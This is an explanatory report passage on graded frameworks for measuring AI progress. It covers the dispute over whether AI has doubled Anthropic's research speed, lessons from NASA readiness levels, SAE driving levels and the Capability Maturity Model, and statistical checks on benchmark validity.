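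### Has AI doubled Anthropic's speed?

The choice between these two standards matters most when a result is close to the threshold. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and the dispute is over whether AI has doubled the company's rate of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's own indicators.

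METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and says it looks as if Anthropic has crossed it. If a level counts as reached once the developer cannot rule it out, the private estimate was enough, so "not yet" is defensible only if the threshold requires proof.

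More measurement may not settle the matter. METR found that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace may or may not have doubled. The estimate also depends on which models METR includes. According to thezvi, it was about 1.7 before METR added recent models that Anthropic uses internally.

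The figure of 1.9 covers every cause of faster progress, while the public report's claim was about AI's contribution. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused two thirds of it, for example, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.6 times its old value.

Another approach starts with how much more work each researcher gets done. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers would need to work only about five times as fast. In METR's interviews and informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Taken at face value, a 12-fold gain is well above what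 Redwood thinks would double progress, but far below Anthropic's estimate. Neither conclusion is reliable, because people are poor judges of their own productivity, but the gap shows that a precise cut-off is of little use without an agreed way to measure it.

Outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. METR had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the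 details would show other developers how to go faster. He also promises a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its own safety policy.

His concern is reasonable, but readers then have to trust a verdict without seeing the reasons for it. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations. If each examined the same private data and published its own verdict on the threshold, readers could at least see whether the verdicts agreed.

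| Ladder | Cut-off | Task set | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five stages | a one-line description | none fixed | OpenAI | no duties |
| OECD indicators | most of a level's description, met reliably | nine human abilities, some of them physical | experts recruited by the OECD | advice to governments |
| R&D Automation Index | how much human direction a task still needs | Anthropic's AI research and development | Anthropic's own models | a public figure |
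| OpenAI's High and Critical | more dangerous, or entirely new, routes to severe harm | weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI | OpenAI | safeguards before release, or during development too |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | significant help with known or new weapons | chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic | stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's threshold for AI research | roughly a doubling of progress | the company's overall progress | Anthropic, with a review by METR | an early warning |

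## What do graded scales outside AI show?

The graded scales that AI companies and public bodies use are only a few years old, so nobody has had much time to test whether their levels predict anything. Other engineering fields have older scales. NASA has rated the maturity of its technology since the 1970s, the US Department of Defense has sponsored a scale for software contractors since the 1980s, and carmakers have sorted automated driving into levels since 2014.

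### Technology Readiness Levels

According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale in 1974. NASA formally defined the scale's seven levels in 1989 and expanded it to nine in the 1990s. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* sets out what a team must have built and what evidence it must produce at each level.

| TRL | What the team has | Evidence required |
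|---|---|---|
| 1 | basic scientific principles | a peer-reviewed publication |
| 2 | an idea for an application, still speculative | a written description of its feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | proof of concept for the critical functions | results that confirm predictions of the key parameters |
| 4 | a rough version that works in the laboratory | test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
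| 5 | a better version that works in simulated operating conditions | test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of what scaling up requires |
| 6 | a high-fidelity prototype that works under critical conditions | test results that agree with predictions |
| 7 | a prototype that works in the actual operating environment | test results that agree with predictions |
| 8 | the final product, tested for its intended environment | test results that verify the predictions |
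| 9 | the final product in use on a mission | documented results from the mission |

From TRL 3 to TRL 8, a team has to predict how its device will perform and show that the prediction was right. Suppose engineers expect a battery to last 10 hours in the cold and it lasts 14. The wrong prediction shows that the engineers don't yet understand how cold affects the battery, so they can't be confident about how it will perform in colder places. None of the AI ladders in the previous section requires such predictions. Before a test, a developer could easily write down which kinds of task its system will fail.

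A technology readiness level (TRL) measures maturity, not quality. A rocket engine that flew in the 1960s is at TRL 9, while a far better design on a test bench may be at TRL 4. The rating also applies only to a particular use, so a camera proven in Earth orbit is still unproven in the radiation around Jupiter.

Even this scale is still ambiguous after half a century. NASA's heading for TRL 6 requires a demonstration in an "operational" environment, but its description of the hardware requires only a "relevant" one. A vacuum chamber can reproduce the relevant conditions of space, but the operational environment is space itself, and that difference is supposed to separate TRL 6 from TRL 7.

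The distinction matters because managers use TRL 6 as a checkpoint. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that nine of the 11 major NASA projects with critical technologies in 2024 reached TRL 6 by the preliminary design review. Project teams gave these ratings themselves, and a team that wants its project to continue has a reason to rate it generously.

### Does a low TRL predict delays and higher costs?

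The GAO has long argued that it does. In a 2006 assessment of US weapon programs, it found that research and development costs had grown by an average of 34.9 percent in programs that began with immature technologies, and by 4.8 percent in those that began with mature ones. Immaturity may not explain all of the difference, because ambitious programs are more likely to need new technology and might have overrun anyway.

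*Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) found that spacecraft with lower average TRLs tended to slip further behind schedule. *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011) re-examined some of the 2007 paper's claims using 28 of the same NASA programs. In a sample that small, a correlation of −0.5 between TRL and delay would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.16 to −0.74, which includes both weak and strong relationships.

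Averaging TRLs also lets high scores compensate for low ones, as averaging AI abilities does. A spacecraft with nine parts at TRL 9 and one at TRL 3 has an average of 8.4, but it can't do its job until the part at TRL 3 works.

*Using TRLs to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Metcalf, Schendt and Vera, 2022) uses the levels differently, to forecast when a new program will finish. It feeds the dates on which past programs reached their milestones into a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the new program many times with randomly varied durations and produces a range of finishing dates. The forecast comes from the records of earlier programs, and the level mainly shows which records to consult. AI developers have few comparable records of what happened after a system reached a given level.

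*Technology readiness levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) identified 15 difficulties with using TRLs from interviews at seven organizations. Some concern complex systems, since a TRL describes one component and gives little information about whether the components work together. Others concern planning and reviews, and the rest concern the validity of the ratings, which can be subjective and imprecise. *Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020) reports that organizations nevertheless use the ratings for multimillion-dollar decisions. Users' complaints show where the scale causes trouble but not how often it leads to a wrong decision. Bakke and Haskins (2018) found reports of good experiences as well as bad ones.

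AI has the same problem with components, since passing separate tests of memory, planning and perception doesn't show that a system can combine them.

### The SAE levels of driving automation

Morris and colleagues modeled "Levels of AGI" on the driving automation levels of SAE International, an engineering association, but the two scales measure different things. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving into several jobs and assigns each to a person or to the system.

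| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | driver | driver | driver | not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | system does one, driver the other | driver | driver | limited conditions |
| 2: Partial | system | driver | driver | limited conditions |
| 3: Conditional | system | system | a person, when alerted | limited conditions |
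| 4: High | system | system | system | limited conditions |
| 5: Full | system | system | system | wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive |

The limited conditions are the system's operational design domain, which can include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. No level requires the system to reach a particular percentile of driving skill. The definition of Level 5 uses a skilled driver only to set where the car must be able to go.

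Small differences in what the human does can change a car's level of driving automation. In *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an SAE International interview, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the levels, describes a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car is at Level 3 if someone in a control room steers it past with a joystick, but at Level 4 if they send it instructions and it steers itself.

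Anthropic's automation index is more like the SAE scale than the DeepMind grid is, because it also grades how people and machines divide the work.

SAE International also says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". It considers it impossible to specify tests that would conclusively establish a system's level, so the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the system to do. A prototype designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 when a test driver sits ready to intervene, and a Level 5 system does not drop to Level 4 because it encounters one road it can't handle. Assigning levels by design works for telling drivers whether they may look away from the road, but it would make no sense for a claim about intelligence, because a developer could claim to have an Expert AGI just because it had designed a system to be one.

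### Do higher driving levels mean better cars?

PAVE's *Safe Autonomy*, which proposes simpler categories, warns that the levels do not form a linear progression and that a higher level is not necessarily safer. SAE International likewise calls the levels nominal, meaning the numbers are only labels, and denies that they imply any order of merit, sophistication or deployment.

A higher SAE level of driving automation does not always require better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, because nothing unexpected can get in their way. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads in bad weather needs much better technology. The levels also arrived out of order. According to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the scale from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Waymo offered Level 4 taxis in 2020, a year before Honda became the first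 manufacturer to sell a Level 3 car.

Some carmakers have since moved back from Level 3 to Level 2. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, that Mercedes-Benz is expected to do the same, and that Stellantis shelved its own program in 2025. Until recently, Level 3 systems worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved German motorways, and they cost €6,000 to €7,000. BMW's newer Level 2 system costs a fraction of that and allows hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, as long as the driver keeps watching the road.

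SAE International is partly responsible for the confusion. OEM Off-Highway's *Levels of driving automation are defined in new SAE International standard J3016* reproduces the original announcement, which included the phrase "a step-wise progression through the levels", and the 2021 edition of the standard still contains it. The levels are also ordered in one respect, because at each step the system takes over more of the driving or does it in more places. A reader who sees levels numbered from 0, "no automation", to 5, "full automation", will naturally take 5 as the goal.

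Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, argue that the SAE scale now benefits developers far more than the public. They object that the levels imply that progress means more autonomy, when people need to know where and for whom the technology would be useful. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, made a similar criticism before the SAE scale existed. Its 2012 report, quoted in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a basis for planning development.

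Wendling replies that the levels are a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and consistent, and that people couldn't have these arguments without a shared vocabulary. She says the standard is for engineers, although SAE International has published a simplified version for everyone else. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, the 2018 revision clarified "frequently misunderstood concepts". The 2021 edition added more clarifications and defined remote driving and remote assistance. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, see these changes as a strength, because the standard first gave engineers common terms and later covered human roles and fleet operations.

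Better definitions may not be enough to help the public tell levels apart. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* reports surveys in which consumers distinguished the extremes best, both with the six SAE levels and with a proposed alternative. It suggests telling people only whether they are "driving" or "riding". The names in the DeepMind grid could confuse people in a similar way, since few will know what standard "Competent" refers to.

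Engineers need more detail. SAE International says an accurate description of most systems requires both the level and the operating domain. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) combines them in a short code. One example covers US highways in mixed traffic at under 60 km/h, by day and night, in dry and wet conditions but without ice, snow or fog. The code makes it obvious that two Level 4 systems may have little in common.

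### What happens when a level has consequences?

The border between Levels 2 and 3 matters most to carmakers because, according to S&P Global, the manufacturer becomes liable at Level 3. That gives companies a reason to improve a car's abilities while leaving the driver responsible. Many in the industry call the result "Level 2+". Wendling insists that no such level exists, since the person in the driver's seat either has to watch the road or does not. But according to The Next Web's *SAE’s vehicle automation classification system is bunk*, nobody enforces the levels, so companies interpret them as they like.

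AI developers could respond to duties in the same way. If a law imposed strict safeguards on systems that work without supervision, a company could require its customers to click "approve" after every step. The system would remain officially supervised even if customers approved every step without reading it. A framework that grades what a system can do, as Morris and colleagues propose, would be harder to evade in this way than one that grades how people use it.

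### The Capability Maturity Model

The US Department of Defense wanted to know which contractors could deliver software on time, so it funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to develop the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). The model grades how an organization works rather than the software it produces.

| Level | How the organization develops software |
|---|---|
| 1: Initial | without a stable process, so success depends on individual effort |
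| 2: Repeatable | with basic management of cost, schedule and requirements, so it can repeat earlier successes |
| 3: Defined | with a documented standard process that all its projects adapt |
| 4: Managed | with detailed measurements of the process and of the software's quality |
| 5: Optimizing | with continuous improvement based on those measurements |

The 1993 version has 18 areas of practice, each assigned to a level from 2 to 5. To reach a level, an organization must meet the goals of every applicable area at that level and all lower levels. If it meets the goals of 17 areas but does not track versions of its code, which is a Level 2 requirement, it stays at Level 1. This is a strict aggregation rule, like Chojecki's gates.

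The rule suits the CMM because the higher practices depend on the lower ones. A firm that doesn't know which version of its code it shipped can't learn much from counting the defects. The case for such a rule is weaker in AI, where a system can do advanced mathematics even if it can't remember yesterday's conversation. The CMM's successor, CMMI, also lets organizations choose a profile that rates each area separately, much as Burnell and colleagues propose for AI.

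Several studies link higher levels to better results. In *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (1994), Herbsleb and colleagues collected data from 13 organizations that were using the model to improve their software processes. At the median, defects reported after release fell 39 percent a year and productivity rose 35 percent a year. But the Software Engineering Institute ran this study of its own model, and organizations with disappointing results had less reason to take part.

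*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 products from a single firm. Products built with more mature processes had fewer defects. Those processes took extra effort, but the firm saved more by having less to fix, so total effort and development time fell. Studying one firm avoids comparing well-run companies with badly run ones. However, a firm may also gain experience and better tools as it moves up the maturity levels, and those effects are hard to separate from the effect of the process.

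Firms that choose to be assessed also differ from those that do not, so they can have fewer defects even if assessment has no effect. Suppose that 40 of 100 firms are well run and have 2 defects per thousand lines of code, while the other 60 have 6. Thirty of the well-run firms seek an assessment, but only 10 of the others do. Without any effect from assessment, the assessed firms average 3 defects per thousand lines, 44 percent fewer than the average of about 5.3 for the rest.

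A buyer who only wants a good supplier may not mind, because the rating still identifies better firms. But it would mislead a government that required every contractor to reach Level 3 in the hope of improving its software. Similarly, if AI developers who volunteer for outside grading have fewer accidents, that does not show that compulsory grading would prevent accidents at other developers.

### What could a framework of AGI borrow?

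The most useful thing to copy from NASA is a list of the evidence required for each level, including predictions the developer makes before the test. For a system to count as Competent at bookkeeping, for example, its developer might have to predict its error rate on private accounts from unfamiliar businesses, then show in a trial that the prediction was accurate. The evidence could come from more realistic conditions at each level, from laboratory tests to supervised work. Requiring actual use, as TRL 9 does, would conflict with Morris and colleagues' decision to grade potential.

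The SAE scale shows why each level needs a stated domain. A label such as "Competent at written office work in English, for tasks of up to a day, with web search" is much more informative than "Competent". But an AGI framework also grades how broad the domain is, so it needs a minimum breadth for each general level. Otherwise a developer could reach a high level by choosing easy surroundings, as the airport shuttles do.

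Of the three scales, the CMM has the strongest tradition of independent assessment. In the GAO's figures, NASA's projects rated their own technology, and carmakers assign their own SAE levels. Formal CMM evaluations use trained assessors, and a customer can send its own team to a supplier. Under CMMI, though, the organization being assessed usually hires the lead assessor, who may hope to be hired again. For AI, a regulator or a group of customers could choose the assessor and charge the developer.

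Other advantages of these scales are harder to transfer to AGI. A NASA team can define the relevant environment at TRL 4 because it knows what it is building and where it will go. A general system has no single mission, so a readiness scale fits a particular product, such as an AI that reads chest scans, better than AGI as a whole. A model that moved from reading scans to talking to patients would have to start again several levels lower.

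Driving is also a fairly stable task. A motorway in 2026 is much like one in 2014, whereas cognitive work changes as people hand parts of it to machines. Formal CMMI ratings expire, traditionally three years after the assessment, partly to account for change. An AGI rating could expire too, but probably much sooner, given how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose.

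## How could a graded framework be tested against evidence?

Researchers have checked technology readiness levels against later delays, and software maturity levels against later defects. A framework of AGI needs similar checks, because testers could specify every task, percentile and time limit and still measure something other than general ability.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, shows how this can happen. In one question, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is sexist or because it reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models and found that their ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A good BBQ score may therefore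 be weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

This is a failure of construct validity, since BBQ's accuracy score seems to measure something other than bias. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as bias, reasoning or general intelligence. Testers can't compare a score with the true amount, as they could check a kitchen scale with a known weight. Instead, they have to work out what else should be true if the test is valid, and then see whether it is. A graded framework should pass at least four such checks:

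- **Order:** a system that reaches a high level also passes the tests for the levels below it.
- **Agreement:** two reasonable task sets give the same system the same level.
- **Prediction:** the level predicts how well systems do outside the test.
- **Replacement:** the level keeps its meaning when testers replace the tasks.

Many of the benchmarks a framework might use come with little evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Only 53.4 percent of the 445 papers in the *Measuring what Matters* review offered any evidence of this construct validity. About a third compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The review covers major research conferences up to 2024, so it leaves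 out many benchmarks published by companies.

### Is there one scale to divide into levels?

A graded framework makes most sense if AI systems differ mainly in how much they have of one general ability. Researchers can check this by applying factor analysis to the systems' test scores. If the systems that do best at mathematics also do best at coding and science, a single factor will account for most of the variation in scores.

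*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that an early study of 591 language models by Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 60 percent in typical tests of people. Ilić and Gignac interpreted the factor as a sign of achievement, meaning what the models had learned, rather than intelligence. The models they studied are now several generations old.

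Krakauer analysed 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. One factor accounted for 90 percent of the variance. He also split the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Variance the leading factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
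| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened after early 2024 because developers began to specialise, for example by building models that reason at length before they answer. But the share fell from 92 percent among eight models to 64 percent among four, and he treats the last figure as descriptive only. Chance could easily produce 64 percent. Four models can differ from each other in at most three independent ways, so the leading factor must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, the leading factor reached 64 percent in about one shuffle out of 20, and with four models this would happen more often. The table therefore can't show whether a general factor has survived since September 2024.

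Another problem with the 90 percent figure is that steady progress alone can create a general factor. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase as children grow up. Benchmark scores can correlate for the same reason. For example, the average model might score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on each of two unrelated benchmarks in four successive years, with each model's score on each benchmark randomly 10 points above or below that year's average. Within any one year, a model's score on one benchmark is unrelated to its score on the other. Over all four years, however, the correlation is 0.83, because the release date accounts for 500 of the 600 units of variance on each benchmark. With five such benchmarks, a single factor would account for 87 percent of the variance, even though the example includes no general ability.

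To allow for this, Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores. The leading factor then accounted for 77 percent of the variance instead of 90, so progress over time explains only part of the pattern. Differences in model size may explain some of the rest, since developers often release a large and a small model together, and the large one tends to be better at most things.

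Even a very strong factor would not show that any of the models is general. Factor analysis detects only differences between models, so a memory test that every model fails has no effect on the result. The factor would be a good reason to rank the models on one scale, but the top model could still have a serious gap in its abilities.

### Do systems reach the levels in order?

On a Guttman scale, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman, anyone who passes a hard item also passes all the easier ones. Someone who can run a marathon, for example, can also run a mile. To check whether a framework's levels form such a scale, testers would give every system the tests for every level, including levels that seem far too high for it. This invented example has five systems and four levels.

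| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| C | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| D | pass | **fail** | pass | fail |
| E | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |

A, B and C fit the order. D passes Level 3 without passing Level 2, and E passes Level 4 without passing Level 3. Changing one result each for D and E would restore the order, so 18 of the 20 results fit. That is 90 percent, the traditional minimum for a Guttman scale. It is less impressive than it sounds, because ignoring the order and guessing the most common result at each level would get 15 of the 20 right. Using the order removes three of the five mistakes left by that method.

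Google DeepMind's grid passes this check automatically if testers compare systems with the same people on the same tasks at Levels 2 to 4, because any system at the 90th percentile is also above the 50th. Passing in that case provides no evidence for the grid. The check becomes useful when each level has its own tests, as it would in OpenAI's five stages, or when a higher level adds a required ability.

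Even if the stages always appeared in order, that order might only reflect what developers chose to work on first. If every company built chatbots before agents, every agent would be able to hold a conversation, and the two stages would seem to have a natural order. A single agent trained to operate machinery but not to chat would break the pattern. Testers should therefore include unusual systems as well as the best-known chatbots.

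The order of the levels is most likely to fail when it has to fit both people and machines. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that most people score almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles but close to chance on doctoral-level science questions such as those in GPQA. Many AI models do the opposite. If a framework put the puzzles at Level 2 and the science questions at Level 3, those models would pass Level 3 without passing Level 2. Swapping the levels would create the same problem for most people.

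### Do different task sets give the same level?

Desai and colleagues compared model rankings on 48 benchmarks, after dropping eight with unsuitable results. Some tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and the others tested aspects of safety such as bias and privacy. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark often matched rankings on the knowledge benchmarks as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks.

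They also tested whether assuming a separate ability for each benchmark predicted individual answers better than assuming one shared ability. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by an average of 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge. For two reasoning benchmarks, the improvement was 0.016.

This is encouraging for a framework that gives each system one level, since different capability benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. It is less encouraging for one that reports reasoning and knowledge separately, because the two results may contain much the same information. However, Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability. Their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the smallest are probably bad at both reasoning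 and knowledge. Such large differences in overall ability could hide a real difference between reasoning and knowledge.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer and scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks that use another language model as the judge resembled each other especially closely. Two multiple-choice task sets might therefore agree partly because both are multiple choice, so a fair check of agreement would use sets with different formats.

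Two task sets that rank models similarly may also place the same model at different levels, because one set may be much harder than the other. GPT-5.2's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, for example, are far apart, and they would be just as far apart if the two tests ranked every model identically. Having the same people do both sets and basing the cut-offs on their results would remove some of this difference, but only if the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI.

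In a direct check, two teams would independently write task sets from the same rules, then use them to grade the same 100 systems. Fourati's comparison with ARC-AGI-2 covered only two models. The teams would have to allow for agreement by chance. If each set put 80 systems at Emerging and 20 at Competent, and the two results were unrelated, they would still agree on about 68 systems, so agreement on 75 would be poor.

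Disagreement would not always mean that one set is invalid. If one team counts speed as part of intelligence and the other does not, both may have measured what they intended. Similarly, Desai and colleagues suggest that many safety benchmarks agree only weakly, possibly because their developers mean different things by the same word. In such cases, the framework would need more specific rules before anyone could judge the tests.

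### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. A framework that lasts a decade will need its tasks replaced several times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by linking old and new benchmarks through models tested on both.

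Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is:

score = 1 / [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Two models with no test in common can be compared through a third model that has taken both tests. Suppose the old and new benchmarks both have a slope of 2. An old model has taken only the old benchmark and a new model only the new one, and each scored 50 percent. The third model scored 73 percent on the old benchmark and 27 percent on the new one. According to the formula, it is half a unit above the old benchmark's difficulty and half a unit below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore one unit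 harder, and the new model is one unit more capable than the old model. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 88 percent on the old benchmark.

Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so a computer looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

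The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues accept that this is false but consider it a useful simplification. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts on average for 81 percent of the variation in results. It fits less well when developers specialise. For example, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and worse than predicted on a benchmark that includes images.

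The index connects old tasks to new ones, but its values can still change. Epoch AI says that a model's value may shift slightly when new results come in for other models. The values also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. If a framework set the threshold for a level at a certain value, a system near that threshold could change level without anyone retesting it.

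Testers could find out how serious this is by removing some of the benchmarks, recalculating the index and counting how many systems change level. They should also write new questions of the same kind as the old ones. *Measuring what Matters* reports that models scored significantly worse on new questions written to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models had probably seen some of the original questions, or very similar ones, during training. A level based on the original questions would have overstated their ability at mathematics.

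### Where would people go on the index?

The ECI scale has no built-in human level. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The index has no maximum, and calculating it doesn't require testing people. A score of 150 therefore shows how a model compares with other models, but not whether it matches the median adult.

Equal distances on the index may not represent equal gains in ability either. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The distances depend on the curve the statisticians chose, so levels placed at 130, 140 and 150 would look evenly spaced only because of that choice.

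The obvious solution is to add people as test-takers. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does this with nine groups, including average people, experts and committees of experts. To fit everyone on one scale, the paper had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. It then brought them back and used four scales, named after the benchmarks that defined them: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks) and older question-answering tests.

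By late August 2026, the leading models were above every human group in science and close to skilled generalists on long tasks. On the abstract puzzles, they were probably above average people but below experts. A single human level would have hidden these differences. Even the lead in science doesn't necessarily show greater scientific skill. On one chemistry benchmark, experts in the field scored 43 percent and the best model 81 percent, but its authors attribute the gap more to the range of what models can recall than to skill at doing science.

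The human positions are also uncertain. The authors had results for only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-takers and benchmarks. To get a stable answer, they had to assume, among other things, that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at every skill. Even so, four of their ten runs put the human groups in different places, and in those four the leading models were still below average people on the puzzles. More data from people would help, but it might confirm that people and AI models do not fit on one scale.

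### What if the answer key is wrong?

A framework that requires a fixed percentage assumes that a perfect system would score 100 percent. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of them. Some of those errors may have been harmless, but a system can lose marks for a right answer when the answer key is wrong.

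OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that solved every problem correctly could therefore score as low as 84 percent and miss a framework's 90 percent threshold. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score might partly reflect memory.

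High pass marks also measure capability less precisely. Near the top of a benchmark, a large difference in capability changes the score very little, so a few faulty questions can decide whether a system passes. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the loss of precision with a simple model of the ECI. In that model, a score of 50 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath corresponds to an ECI of about 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 percent corresponds to 176, give or take 4.

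Testers should check the tasks before they set the percentage, ideally by having several qualified people solve each one independently. They should also check both the tasks that systems fail and a random sample of those they pass. Checking only the failures, as OpenAI did, finds tests that reject good answers but misses tests that accept bad ones, so every correction would raise the scores.

### Does a level predict anything outside the test?

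Even tasks with perfect answer keys may have little to do with real work. A test has predictive validity to the degree that it predicts something other than its own result. Krakauer notes that in people, the general factor strongly predicts success at work and in education. Burnell and colleagues make a comparable prediction for AI when they hypothesize that a weak faculty leads to failures in the real world.

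Ho and colleagues checked whether their capability scores could predict METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60 percent of the models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85 percent of the variation. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62 percent. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon, although it and METR's tasks both involve software. A combined score therefore seems more useful than most single benchmarks, and a benchmark can predict poorly even within its own field.

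But this compares one set of tests with another. Scores on both also rise over time, so a model's release date would probably predict its time horizon fairly well too. Real work can give different results. OpenAI's records of its own research suggested much shorter time horizons than METR's tasks did.

The tasks themselves may explain part of the gap. *Measuring what Matters* found that fewer than 10 percent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Questions from real exams can also be misleading. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with the awkward numbers in a company's accounts.

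A better check would be a trial at work, in which testers grade several bookkeeping systems and publish the levels in advance. Accounting firms would use the systems on new accounts without knowing their levels, and independent accountants would count the errors. If the Expert systems made no fewer serious errors than the Competent ones, the distinction between the two levels would be useless for choosing a bookkeeping system. Testers should also check whether the level predicts errors better than the release date does, because a buyer can look up the date for free.

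The trial would need to include some weaker systems, because firms normally use only the best systems they can get, and these may be so similar that even a good test cannot predict which will do better. Since the weaker systems would make more mistakes, the firms could run them on copies of old accounts.

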